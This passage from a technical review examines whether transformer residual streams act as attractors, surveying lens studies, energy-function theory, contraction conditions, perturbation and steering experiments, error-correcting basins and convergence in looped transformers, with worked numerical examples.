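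These results show little improvement in the first half of the layers, but they were measured with the logit lens, which is inaccurate for early layers. With the tuned lens, predictions from Pythia models already improved in the first half, so the logit lens may account for part of the sudden change at the middle. Other evidence still supports the division of labour between layers.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten school mathematics problems, and checked the main results on other Llama and Qwen models. They compared the length of each layer's output with that of the residual stream it is added to. This ratio stayed relatively high through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers. They also measured the cosine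 similarity between each output and the stream. It was near zero in the first layer, where the model gathers context from neighbouring tokens, and then positive for a few layers. It was negative through most of the rest of the first half, which suggests that layers were erasing earlier content. Near the middle it turned positive again, as if layers were now strengthening what the stream already held. Logit lens predictions began to approach the model's final prediction at about the same depth.

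To find where information mixes between tokens, Csordás and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each token's vector mattered to the answer at each layer. In an arithmetic question given to the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered up to about the middle of the network and had little effect after that. The model did not use later layers for later steps of the calculation, which it would have done if it had solved one step and passed the result up to the next. This is evidence against the idea that the whole network improves one running answer. The first half collects and transforms information from the prompt, and the second half mainly adjusts the probabilities for the current token.

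A deeper model seems to spread a similar computation over more and smaller steps, much as gradient descent does with a smaller step size. The same researchers trained linear maps to predict the states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The best predictor of each layer in the large model was the layer at the same relative depth in the small one.

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) adds evidence about when the stream contains signs of the right answer, using Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models with 14 and 30 billion parameters. It recorded each model's states as the model processed a question followed by a proposed answer, and trained detectors to pick the correct answer from several. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, a detector given one state from the middle of the network picked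 correctly 68.6% of the time, compared with 62.2% for a detector given only the changes from layer to layer. Information about correctness was therefore available at mid-depth, before most of the visible refinement of the output. The lower score for changes alone suggests that interpreting an update requires knowing the state it started from. Both detectors judged supplied answers, so the result may not carry over to a model producing its own, and the study did not test whether the paths converge.

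### Whether some quantity falls from layer to layer

If every layer lowered one fixed quantity from whatever state it received, a transformer would look much more like the square-root program. The obvious candidate is the loss. In *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026) measured the loss after each of the 24 layers of RoBERTa, a text model they had trained to judge film reviews. The loss stayed high until the last few layers and jumped at layer 19. They used the same classifier to read every layer, but ordinary training fits it only to the last one, so some of the unevenness may again come from the classifier misreading earlier layers.

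They then trained a second version with a rule that each layer must reduce the average loss by a set fraction. This version's loss fell smoothly, and its accuracy on familiar kinds of input was about the same. A network can therefore learn to reduce the loss steadily, but it does not need to do so to perform the task well, and ordinary training does not require it.

The quantity might also be something other than the loss. Yang, Huang and Wipf (2022), in *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective*, looked for an *energy function*, a single number computed from all the token vectors that the forward pass always lowers. For attention alone they proposed

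E = −Σᵢⱼ exp(−½‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²) + ½ Σᵢ ‖yᵢ‖²

where yᵢ is the vector of token i. The first sum runs over all pairs and makes the energy lower when the vectors are close together. The second makes it lower when they are short. The matching update replaces each vector with a weighted average of all of them, in which nearby vectors count for more. If all the vectors have the same length, the weights are exactly a softmax of dot products, as in real attention.

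Two tokens with one number each show the effect. If they start at 1 and 0, the first update moves them to 0.62 and 0.38, and the second moves them to 0.502 and 0.498. The energy falls from −2.71 to −3.68 and then to −3.75. The tokens merge at 0.5 and stop there, although the energy would be lower, at −4, if both were at 0. This contradicts the theorem's claim that the energy can stop falling only where its slope is zero. Tokens that start at 3 and 2 merge at 2.5. The update pulls the tokens together, but where they meet depends on where they started.

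Including the MLP complicates this because it takes its own downhill step on a second function, which may undo part of what attention achieved. Yang and colleagues proved that the combined energy still falls as long as the state is outside a certain region around the minimum, but inside that region it may rise or fall. Their proof simplifies the MLP to one matrix and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. It also requires symmetric weight matrices, whereas a standard transformer learns separate query and key matrices. A single fixed energy also requires every layer to have the same weights.

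Standard language models do not meet these conditions. The experiments used purpose-built 12-layer models with symmetric weights, in which the average energy fell from layer to layer on two collections of film reviews. It also fell in untrained models with random weights, so the descent comes from the form of the layers and does not measure progress towards a correct answer. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues add that training can make even models designed this way violate the conditions for descent, because ordinary training does not enforce them.

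### Attention can have an attractor that is not an answer

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, worked out where attention leads if it continues forever. They treated depth as continuous time, with each token's vector changing at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ V xⱼ

where Pᵢⱼ is the attention that token i pays to token j and V is the value matrix. The model has one attention head, the same weights at all depths, and no MLPs or layer normalization. The vectors can grow without limit, so most of the theorems describe them after a rescaling that removes the growth.

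The outcome depends on V. If V is the identity matrix and the query and key matrices satisfy a positivity condition, the rescaled tokens move to the boundary of a convex polytope, a many-sided solid with the same dimension as the vectors. From almost all starting points they end at its corners, and there are far fewer corners than tokens. If V has a single largest eigenvalue that is positive, the tokens gather on at most three parallel hyperplanes, again under a condition on the queries and keys. If V is minus the identity and queries match keys in the simplest way, every token shrinks to zero.

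These are attractors in the mathematical sense, but the tokens converge on one another rather than on the right next word. The initial tokens determine where the clusters form, so moving a token may produce a cluster somewhere else. Geshkovski and colleagues found that some learned value matrices have a single positive leading eigenvalue, and a few real models, such as ALBERT, share weights between layers. A standard transformer violates the other assumptions, and it stops after a fixed number of layers. Unlimited merging would also be harmful, because the model has to keep the words of the prompt distinct.

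### A condition under which disturbances must shrink

The theorem that bears most directly on Flint's definition needs no energy function. Fein-Ashley (2025), in *Flowing Through Layers*, assumed that every layer adds a small multiple of the same function f, so that a deep stack approximates the smooth motion dx/dt = f(x). Suppose there is a constant λ such that, for every pair of states x and y,

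(f(x) − f(y)) · (x − y) ≤ λ‖x − y‖²

Mathematicians call this a one-sided Lipschitz condition. The left side is the rate at which half the squared distance between the two states changes. If λ is negative, the distance between any two states shrinks at least as fast as e^(λt), so a disturbed run converges to the undisturbed one.

Real layers move the state in jumps, which can overshoot. If f never changes by more than L times the distance between two states, then one step, x + f(x), multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 + 2λ + L². In Network A, λ is −0.2 and L is 0.2, which gives 0.64, or the familiar factor of 0.8 for the distance itself. The rule f(x) = −3x also has a negative constant, λ = −3, but each step turns x into −2x and doubles every error. For jumps, this bound guarantees that errors shrink only if L² is smaller than −2λ. Fein-Ashley addresses this by assuming "sufficiently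 small" steps. Small enough steps do shrink errors, but sometimes more slowly than the rate stated for a stack of separate layers.

The paper's experiments used artificial systems, mostly a set of ten linear equations chosen to be stable, so they do not show whether trained transformers meet the condition. There are two reasons to think a standard transformer does not meet it for every pair of states. The first is that in Pythia models, attention and the MLP both take a rescaled copy of the stream as input, so a layer adds practically the same amount to x as to 2x. The left side of the condition is then about zero for that pair, which rules out a clearly negative λ. This failure matters little in practice, because the final rescaling removes most differences in length.

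The other reason is that a contraction would also bring together the streams of different prompts, such as those about the capitals of France and Japan. At Network A's rate, 32 layers would shrink their difference to less than a thousandth of its original size, erasing what each prompt asked along with any errors. A useful transformer could therefore satisfy the condition only for states near the path of one prompt, or only in directions that do not encode what the prompt asked.

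### Why refinement leaves attraction open

Neither the cosine nor a lens could distinguish Network A from Network B, although only A recovers from a disturbance. If c were the right answer, both networks would have a cosine of exactly −1 with the gradient in every layer, and a lens would show the same smooth approach to c in both.

The second half of the network makes many small adjustments to the current token's prediction, and these could offset a small error if they depend on the state in the right way. But the pattern Csordás and colleagues found there, in which layers strengthen what the stream already contains, might strengthen an error along with the answer.

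## Does a disturbed residual stream return to its course?

To find out which of these happens, an experimenter has to change the residual stream partway through a forward pass and follow the change through the remaining layers. Several groups have done this, mostly on open models with about 8 billion parameters. Nearly all found some form of recovery, but they measured it differently, and some of the measures would show recovery even in a network that corrects nothing.

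### Moving the state to another place

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, looked for an attractor in Llama 3.1 8B by moving the state and tracking where it went. The model has 32 layers, and each token's vector has 4,096 entries. The researchers recorded the last token's vector at every depth for 1,000 passages and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these vectors varied most. The top two directions formed a flat map on which each run of the model traces a curve. They then replaced the state at a chosen layer with a point from a grid on this map, typically ten by ten, and followed it through the next few layers.

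States moved at layers 7, 15 and 23, about a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through the network, tended to come back towards the undisturbed curve. States moved at layer 0 scattered and often ended far from it, and those moved at layer 31 did worse still. The numbering starts at 0, so layer 31 is the last layer and almost no computation remained to correct the disturbance. These results do not match the abstract, which places the attractor-like behaviour in the "lower layers", because recovery was poor at layer 0 and good as late as layer 23.

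All the disturbed runs used a single prompt, a line spoken by the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A grid point on the map sets the replacement vector's values in only two directions. The other 4,094 took their average values over all the recorded states, so the vector lost nearly everything specific to the prompt. A return on the map therefore shows that later layers carry an average state along the usual route, not that the network recovered the prompt's content. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that such jumps may not resemble subtler changes to the state.

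### How a growing stream can imitate recovery

Most other experiments make a smaller change, and many track the cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The residual stream vector usually gets longer with depth, and this growth alone can push the cosine towards 1.

Suppose the stream is a vector of length 10, and someone adds a push of length 5 at right angles to it. The cosine between the disturbed and undisturbed streams falls to 10/√(10² + 5²) = 0.894, or an angle of about 27 degrees. Now suppose the later layers add exactly what they would have added without the push. The undisturbed stream grows to length 100, still at right angles to the push, and the push stays at length 5. The cosine is then 100/√(100² + 5²) = 0.999, or an angle of less than 3 degrees. A graph of the cosine would show an almost complete recovery,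 although no layer reacted to the push. Network B's error likewise shrank as a percentage of x but not in absolute terms.

The change in relative error is the product of two factors:

(relative error at the end) / (relative error at the start) = (‖δ_end‖ / ‖δ_start‖) × (‖x_start‖ / ‖x_end‖)

Here δ is the difference between the two runs and x is the undisturbed stream. The first factor measures correction and the second measures dilution. In the example they are 1 and 0.1. If the layers had also cut the push from 5 to 2, the first factor would fall to 0.4, but most of the apparent recovery would still be dilution. Dilution is not attraction, because it leaves the whole push in the stream, though it does protect the output because of the final rescaling.

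Raw distance can mislead in the opposite direction. *Relevant and Irrelevant* (2026), which applies methods from statistical physics to attention, uses cosine distance because growth of the stream could inflate the raw distance even while the network suppresses a perturbation. This happens if layers lengthen the stream by multiplying what is already there, which also stretches the difference between the two runs. If layers instead add the same vector to both runs, the raw distance stays correct and the cosine distance misleads. Reporting the lengths of both the stream and the difference avoids having to guess which kind of growth occurred.

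*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026) corrupted prompts with typing errors, scanning errors, stray spaces and sound-alike words, then compared the clean and corrupted runs at each layer using one minus the cosine. In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, only 0 to 5% of the initial difference had disappeared by the last layer, except with sound-alike words, where 35 to 40% had. Phi-3.5 removed 34 to 60% and Gemma-2-9B 21 to 51%. Because growth of the stream biases the cosine towards showing recovery, it could account for some of the recovery in Phi and Gemma, but it makes the lack of recovery in the other three more convincing. The difference also grew more across the layers in larger Qwen2.5 models. Its average in the deepest third of the layers was 1.6 times that in the shallowest third at 1.5 billion parameters, and 4.1 times at 14 billion.

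A typing error differs from a push in the middle of a run because it changes the input, so the network never receives the correct word. A large internal difference also doesn't always make the answer wrong. With three other kinds of typing error, Llama-3-8B's vectors ended much further from the clean run than Phi-3.5's did, but Llama still got 87 to 90% of its originally correct answers right, compared with 60 to 72% for Phi.

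### Injected concepts leave a trace

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, added concept vectors to the residual stream of the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their vector for "betrayal", for example, was the average internal state for sentences about betrayal minus the average for sentences about loyalty. The cosine between the disturbed and undisturbed streams returned towards 1 over the following layers. The length of the difference between the streams along the injected direction also decayed roughly exponentially. Growth of the stream cannot cause this second decay, because the measure does not divide by the stream's length.

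Rotation could cause it, however. If a layer turns a push of length 5 by 90 degrees, none of the push remains along the original direction, but its length is still 5. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) calculated the Jacobian of every layer in three models. About 98% of the eigenvalues of the average Jacobians came in complex pairs, which indicate rotation combined with stretching or shrinking. Hahami and colleagues did not report the length of the whole difference, which would have shown whether the push shrank or only rotated.

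Another of their experiments shows that the disturbance survived in some form. They gave the model ten sentences, injected a concept into the tokens of one, and asked the model which sentence it was. With a moderate injection at layer 2, the model was right 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy fell to chance for injections beyond layer 8.

A version with five sentences showed how the information travelled. After an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in layer 3 increased their attention most to the altered sentence. The right answer then emerged slowly in the last token's vector, where the logit lens detected it in 28% of cases at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, against 20% by chance. So the injected direction faded, but its effects built up at another token. If the state is defined as the residual stream of all tokens, the state did not return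 to its course.

The prompt had told the model to look for an injection, which may have made the trace matter more than it would in ordinary text. But injections also affected answers to unrelated questions. A strong injection at layer 0 raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.2 even when the model was asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. That multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 25.

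### Layers that cancel the previous layer

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible mechanism for correction in ordinary runs. It compares the vectors that different layers add to the stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, but not in GPT-2 or Phi, each layer's vector tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the network. OLMo 7B learned it between 5% and 21% of the way through training.

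Layers can oppose each other in this way without correcting errors. If one layer always adds 0.3 and the next always subtracts 0.1, the cosine between their outputs is −1, but a disturbance passes through both unchanged. And if a layer cancels part of the previous layer's output on every normal run, the cancellation is part of the stream's usual course rather than a return to it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest something like this, though they did not test it directly. In their account, one layer writes several candidate features, and the next uses additional context to remove those that don't fit. At the last three digits of "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million" into the stream, and the next might remove the wrong ones.

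They also intervened on the stream, which comes closer to Flint's test. Before a layer read the stream, they scaled the previous layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2. The layer's opposition to the contribution grew roughly linearly with the scaling factor. When they removed the contribution, the next layer's output could even point in the same direction as the missing vector. This happened most strongly in early layers.

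An example with invented numbers illustrates how such a response could correct a deviation. Let s be the share of the first layer's contribution present in the stream, and suppose the next layer adds 0.4(0.5 − s) along the same direction.

| First layer's contribution | s before the next layer | Amount the next layer adds | s afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| Normal | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
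| Doubled | 2 | −0.6 | 1.4 |

On the normal run, the layer cancels a fifth of the contribution, leaving 0.8, which is part of the run's normal course. Each disturbed run starts 1 away from the normal run and ends 0.6 away because the layer's response changes with s. If the layer subtracted 0.2 every time, each disturbed run would still end 1 away.

Patrawala and colleagues reported cosines in this experiment, which do not measure how much of a real deviation disappears. Their Jacobian analysis is more informative. They took the fifty directions with the largest shares of the first layer's contribution, which together made up at least 15% of its variance, and calculated how the next layer would respond to a small change along each. In layer pairs that opposed each other, the responses clustered around −1 and +0.5. A response of −1 cancels the change along that direction, and one of +0.5 enlarges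 it by half. In pairs without opposition, most responses were near 0, so a change would persist. A layer can therefore erase some deviations while enlarging others, and the enlarged ones rule out the negative constant that Fein-Ashley's contraction theorem requires.

Even a response of −1 can still involve rotation, because these figures come from the symmetric part of the Jacobian and measure only the part of the response that lies along the original change. For example, a Jacobian with rows (−1, −3) and (3, −1) has a response of −1 in every direction by this method, but adding the layer's output turns a change of (1, 0) into (0, 3), which is perpendicular to the original and three times as long.

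Researchers had already seen related behaviour when they deleted parts of models. Later components make up for some of what the deleted part would have contributed, which researchers call *self-repair*. Patrawala and colleagues cite studies that found it in attention layers and a study in which models kept working after researchers swapped whole layers. Deleting a layer's output is equivalent to subtracting that output from the stream, so self-repair counts as recovery from a perturbation. As in Filan's example of the spare heater, the deleted part may have been active even if deleting it has little effect on the output.

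The boost that followed complete removal in the scaling experiment may be a case of self-repair. Patrawala and colleagues warn that it could have a different cause from the cancelling in normal runs, and that removing a whole contribution puts the model in states it would not otherwise reach. The correction also began to weaken when they amplified the earlier layer's output to more than twice its normal size.

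### How wide the basins are

An attractor needs a basin, and one way to look for the basin's edges is to move gradually from one normal state to another. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the last token's vector after the first layer for two prompts. They then ran the first prompt repeatedly, replacing its vector with a mixture of the two that shifted over 50 steps from entirely the first prompt's to entirely the second's. At each step, they measured how far the vector after the last layer had moved.

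One pair of prompts began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended with either "very" or "in". The final vector barely moved at first, jumped partway through, and then barely moved again. Janiak and colleagues call the parts where it barely moves *stable regions*. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models. The jump was sharper in larger models and sharpened during training, while in untrained models the vector moved at a nearly constant rate. Several other model families behaved similarly, but Gemma did not.

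A network whose layers add fixed amounts would also give a straight line, however much the stream grew. The flat parts therefore show that later layers respond to the state, but not that errors shrink, because the graphs give each distance as a share of the distance between the two prompts' final vectors. Suppose the vectors start 10 apart and end 200 apart. A push of 1 that moves the final vector by 4 would appear as 2% on the graph, although the error had quadrupled. A push that stays within a stable region changes the final vector much less than one that crosses the boundary, but it may still grow.

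When two prompts differed only slightly, such as one ending in "a cloud of mist" and one in "a cloud of dust", the final vector moved almost in proportion to the mixture. The difference between the prompts passed through the network, as it must if the model is to remove errors without erasing the prompt's content.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) examined whether real networks make this distinction. They rotated the last token's vector at layer 2 without changing its length, then measured the raw distance from the undisturbed run at the second-to-last layer. In a network that adds fixed amounts, rotating a vector x by an angle α would produce a distance of 2‖x‖sin(α/2), which is nearly proportional to α when α is small. In six real models, including Gemma-2-9B, the distance stayed low over a range of angles before it climbed.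 They cite earlier evidence that these plateaus become more pronounced when there are more layers between the disturbance and the measurement, as one would expect if each layer does part of the correcting.

The plateau was shorter in directions that carry meaning. The researchers found such directions by comparing prompts that differed in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They measured how far they could rotate the vector towards one such direction, or towards a mixture of two, before the response passed a threshold. They fitted the results with an exponent p, which is 2 if the model treats all mixtures alike. For two equally sensitive directions, the sine of the angle needed to reach the threshold is larger for an even mixture than for either direction alone, by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p). The measured p was about 2.3, which makes the factor 1.05, while random directions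 gave a p of about 2. The models therefore tolerate meaningless changes better than meaningful ones, but a 5% difference does not cleanly separate errors from content.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped the regions in more detail. They drew circles through natural states, which are states that occur when a model reads real text, and calculated how fast the output of a block of layers moves as the input moves around the circle. Every point on such a circle has the same length, and a block that added the same vector everywhere would give a constant speed. In real models, natural states lay in slow regions, with a fast region, or barrier, between any two of them. Artificial vectors with the same average and correlations between entries also lay in slow regions, but pairs of them usually shared one. The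 height of the barrier distinguished natural from artificial pairs with a score of 0.94 to nearly 1, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

In several of these experiments, the researchers removed all text before the token except a start-of-sequence marker. The basins therefore do not depend on attention copying undamaged information from earlier words. But a region is slow only relative to its surroundings, so the maps have the same limitation as Janiak's graphs.

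Finlayson and colleagues also put artificial vectors into the stream and tracked their lengths. Natural vectors grow moderately from layer to layer, but the artificial ones shrank at many layers and then gradually approached the natural growth rate. The researchers interpret this as the network moving strange states into more natural regions. The stream's growth cannot explain the shrinking. However, an artificial vector has no original course to return to, and we cannot tell from a normal growth rate which natural state it has come to resemble.

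A large enough push moves the state from one basin into another. The researchers asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and moved the state at the first token of its reply into a region typical of refusals. The model refused to answer, and its states at later tokens also fell in that region. In another experiment, they added a vector that makes a model switch from English to Chinese, and adjusted its strength for each token so that the state landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. On web text not used for tuning, 6.6% of the model's top predictions were still non-Chinese, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength. This modest improvement shows that the basins help predict what the model will do.

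### Prompts about the same subject

In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) make the bolder claim that the layers draw all prompts about one subject into a common attractor. They gave 28 questions about Harry Potter, Narnia, Star Wars and *The Lord of the Rings* to Llama 3.1 8B. The questions shared almost no keywords, but at layer 24 their vectors formed four clusters, one for each fictional world. Clusters for books appeared at layer 18, for programming languages at layer 19 and for natural languages at layer 27. When they averaged the vectors for *The Lord of the Rings* and decoded the result into words, the words included "Tolkien" and "Auckland", although the questions had not mentioned New Zealand.

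They propose that the layers up to a cluster act like one contraction applied many times. To illustrate this, they fitted a rule V → MV + t that, when repeated, takes the vectors at layer 0 to those at the later layer. But they required M to shrink distances, so we cannot learn from the fit whether the network itself shrinks them. The experiment also compares different prompts. Testing for attraction would require disturbing one prompt's run and checking whether it returned to its course.

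Chytas and Singh display some of the clusters using cosine similarity, which can also rise without any contraction. If two vectors of length 10 are at right angles, and the layers add to each the same vector of length 30, at right angles to both, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.9 while the distance between them stays at 14.1. The clusters are still good evidence that the model has recognised the subject, which is enough for Chytas and Singh to use them to block answers about chosen authors.

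### Narrow and broad disturbances

Recovery also depends on how much of the vector the disturbance changes. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) divides the stream into a few directions close to the model's prediction, in which prompts differ most, and the thousands of remaining directions. A single rotation at an early layer turned the component in those few directions by more than 100 degrees. In models that use all their weights for every token, this component returned to within about a degree of its undisturbed direction by the second-to-last layer. The next-token probabilities changed by less than 0.1 bits of KL divergence.

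Dilution could explain both the recovery in angle and the small change in the probabilities, if later layers write the same large vector into those few directions on both runs. Guda's other intervention shows a clear limit to recovery. When he scrambled the part of the residual stream in the remaining directions without changing its length, the probabilities changed by about 4 bits on average across ten models, and only 6% of the generated texts matched the originals. When he halved the length of that part but kept its direction, the probabilities changed by less than 0.1 bits and 39% of the texts matched.

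After the scrambling, most texts were still coherent but continued differently, and only 2.5% broke down. Whether the network recovered therefore depends on the target set. The basin is very wide if the target is any sensible continuation, but if the target is the answer the undisturbed run would have given, scrambling most of the vector usually takes the state out of the basin.

The later paper by Fernando and Guitchounts describes the response to very small disturbances. They multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers together, as in the product formula for small errors, and calculated the product's *effective rank*, roughly the number of directions that account for most of the disturbance that passes through the layers. It was about 7 out of 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B. In OLMo 3 7B, training reduced it from about 326 to 42. They gave each layer only a single token, so the calculation leaves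 out what attention would bring in from other tokens.

The low effective rank shows that the final state is much more sensitive to some errors than to others. It doesn't show whether most errors shrink, because effective rank depends only on the relative sizes of the singular values. If seven of them were 1,000 and all the others were 2, the effective rank would still be about 7, and every error would at least double. Fernando and Guitchounts also found directions that expand at every depth, and *Chaos in reason* (2026) explains how the residual stream can preserve a disturbance until it grows.

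### What a decisive test would measure

The experiments that best rule out growth of the stream as an explanation are the plateau studies, which measure relative sensitivity, and the work of Patrawala and colleagues, which measures the response of one layer. Experiments that follow a disturbance through many layers mostly report angles or the disturbance's size in a few directions. A decisive test would record the length of the full difference between the disturbed and undisturbed runs, over all directions and tokens, at every layer after the disturbance. It would also record the length of the undisturbed stream at each of those layers.

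The experiment would also need a control run with the same push, in which every later layer adds what it added in the undisturbed run. The difference between the control and undisturbed streams then keeps its original length to the end, and the change in the final probabilities shows how much harm remains after dilution alone. When the layers are free to respond, they have corrected some of the push if the difference ends up shorter than in the control, and amplified it if the difference ends up longer.

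Repeating the test with larger pushes would show where the basin ends, and starting at different depths would show how many layers recovery takes. Disturbing one token in some runs and all of them in others would show how much the recovery relies on intact tokens. Some pushes should be random and others should point towards the state for a different prompt, to test whether the network undoes random errors more fully than changes of subject.

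The test should also include prompts that the model gets wrong. Most of these experiments used the model's own undisturbed run as the target, so a stream that recovered perfectly could still return to a wrong answer, such as "Lyon" for the capital of France.

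## Do transformers that reuse the same layers converge to attractors?

The layers of a standard transformer follow different rules, so they need not share a resting point. A *looped transformer* runs the same block of layers several times within one forward pass. Designers use loops so that a small set of weights can do the work of a deeper stack, and so that they can run more loops on harder problems. The square-root program also repeats one rule, so looped transformers are the most likely kind to meet Flint's definition during a forward pass, if any kind does.

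Many looped language models have three parts. The *prelude*, a few ordinary layers, turns the prompt into vectors. The *recurrent core* is the block that repeats. The *coda*, a few more ordinary layers, turns the final state into probabilities for the next token. Many models also use *input injection*, which means that the core receives the prelude's output again at every loop, together with its own previous state. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, write one loop as

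z(r+1) = F(z(r); x)

Here z(r) is the state of all the tokens after r loops, x is the prompt, and F is the core with its weights fixed. In Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, z starts as random numbers, so the prompt reaches the core only through injection.

Because F is the same at every loop, Kosoy's argument about perturbations applies here, qualified only by the number of loops that remain after a disturbance.

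A fixed point z* satisfies F(z*; x) = z*. Whether it attracts nearby states depends on J, the Jacobian of F at z*. A small error δ becomes roughly Jδ after one loop and Jʳδ after r loops. Such errors shrink to zero if the *spectral radius* of J, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. If it is above 1, some errors grow, and the computer's rounding errors are eventually enough to move the state away from z*. Network A is an iteration of this kind with J = 0.8.

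The condition means that errors shrink eventually, but they can grow first. The matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral radius of 0.5, yet it turns the error (0, 1) into (2, 0.5), which is about twice as long. The error drops below its original length only at the fifth loop, so a model that stopped after four would not have recovered. The condition is also local, so it does not show how far the basin extends.

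### Which models settle

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four models for 128 loops on 256 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. They measured the distance between each layer's state in every loop and its state in the last loop. Huginn, Parcae and Retrofitted Llama (a Llama model that other researchers had converted into a looped one) came close to their final states within a few loops. Ouro, which repeats all of its 24 layers and has no prelude, coda or input injection, kept drifting. The distance is zero at loop 128 by definition, so the evidence for convergence is how early it becomes small. Because the measure is plain distance rather than angle, a state that kept growing in the same direction would not look settled.

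The core contains several layers, and the state after each one settles at its own point. Suppose a core has two layers, one that replaces x with 0.5x + 3 and one that replaces x with 0.5x. Starting from 10, the state goes through 8, 4, 5, 2.5, 4.25 and 2.125, and eventually alternates between 4 after the first layer and 2 after the second. Blayney and colleagues proved that if the whole block has a fixed point, the state after each layer has one too, and these points may differ. They found such cycles in the models that settled. The attractor is therefore a single state when checked once per loop, but a repeating cycle when checked after every layer. The cycle in the example attracts nearby states, unlike the satellite's orbit.

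In Huginn, however, the states of a few tokens circle indefinitely or slide slowly in one direction. Blayney and colleagues counted about 0.02% of tokens doing this, or 0.14% when a long description of the assistant's personality came before the question. They chose the thresholds for this count by eye.

Huang and colleagues trained their own models using Huginn's design and measured when each token settled. They counted a token as settled once every further loop changed its state vector by less than 2% of the vector's length. By that standard, all but two of 13,709 tokens settled within 32 loops. The number of loops needed varied widely, and later tokens often settled before earlier ones. The correlation between a token's position and the number of loops it needed was only 0.14.

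A change of under 2% per loop can still add up, so the same researchers ran a stricter test on 304 texts of more than 1,500 tokens each. A text passed only if every token's change stayed below one part in 100,000 for eight loops in a row. About a third of the texts had not passed by the limit of 1,024 loops. Those that passed typically needed more than a hundred, although the models had trained with an average of five. At the depths people use, then, most states are near a fixed point but still moving slightly.

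### Why the prompt has to enter at every loop

Blayney and colleagues tested untrained 12-layer models with random weights to separate the effect of design from that of training. Most versions with input injection were stable, and none without it were. One version without injection seemed to converge when they measured the cosine similarity between states, but its residual stream was growing without limit, which dilutes each new update. The same dilution complicates experiments on standard transformers.

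*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) gives a deeper reason. Without injection, F depends only on the current state, and the equation F(z) = z has as many conditions as unknowns. For almost every choice of weights, its solutions are therefore isolated points, and there are at most countably many of them. The prompt can affect the outcome only by determining which basin the starting state is in. Labovich also showed that near an attracting fixed point, the effect of a small input change on the final state shrinks exponentially with the number of loops, so training receives hardly any signal about how to use the input.

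When Network A's state is the pair (x, c), it can escape this argument only if each layer passes on c perfectly, so that every pair with x equal to c is a fixed point. If every loop multiplied c by 0.99, a run starting with c = 1 would bring x to about 0.55 after 64 loops, and x would eventually approach 0 whatever the prompt. Injection avoids this by supplying c afresh in each loop.

In one of Labovich's experiments, models trained to compute running sums over strings of 32 bits were tested on strings of 512. Models without injection scored 0% in every configuration. According to his analysis, injection works most reliably when the model also rescales the state after each loop, because a broad range of weights then gives fixed points that attract and depend on the input. However, Ouro's arrangement, which includes a rescaling after each loop, was unstable in the untrained models even with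 injection.

Blayney and colleagues explain the role of injection with a simplified update:

new x = Ax + Be + (what attention and the MLPs add)

The vector e is the injected input, and the matrix A determines how much of the old state carries over. Without injection, A is the identity matrix, whose spectral radius is exactly 1. In trained models with injection, the measured spectral radii were 0.48 for Retrofitted Llama, 0.45 and 0.52 for two other converted models, and 0.24 for Huginn. However, the analysis does not hold for Huginn, because Huginn rescales the residual stream at every layer.

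Even for the other models, these numbers describe only the matrix A. The full Jacobian also includes the response of attention and the MLPs, so errors may not shrink even when A has a small spectral radius. They can also shrink when the radius is 1, as in Network A, which carries x over unchanged but converges because it adds a correction of −0.2 times the error.

A controlled experiment by the same researchers gives better evidence. They trained versions of a small Parcae model with different fixed shares of the old state carried over, using at most 16 loops. When the share was 0.25, the model predicted text equally well at up to 128 loops. With a share of 1, the stream kept growing and predictions got worse beyond 16 loops.

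### How training decides where the state comes to rest

A looped model can also learn a routine that gives the right answer only at one particular loop. For example, if the right answer is c, an update that adds 0.2c every loop takes x from 0 to c in five loops, but after 64 loops x is 12.8c. Huang and colleagues found that ordinary training encourages such routines if the number of loops never varies.

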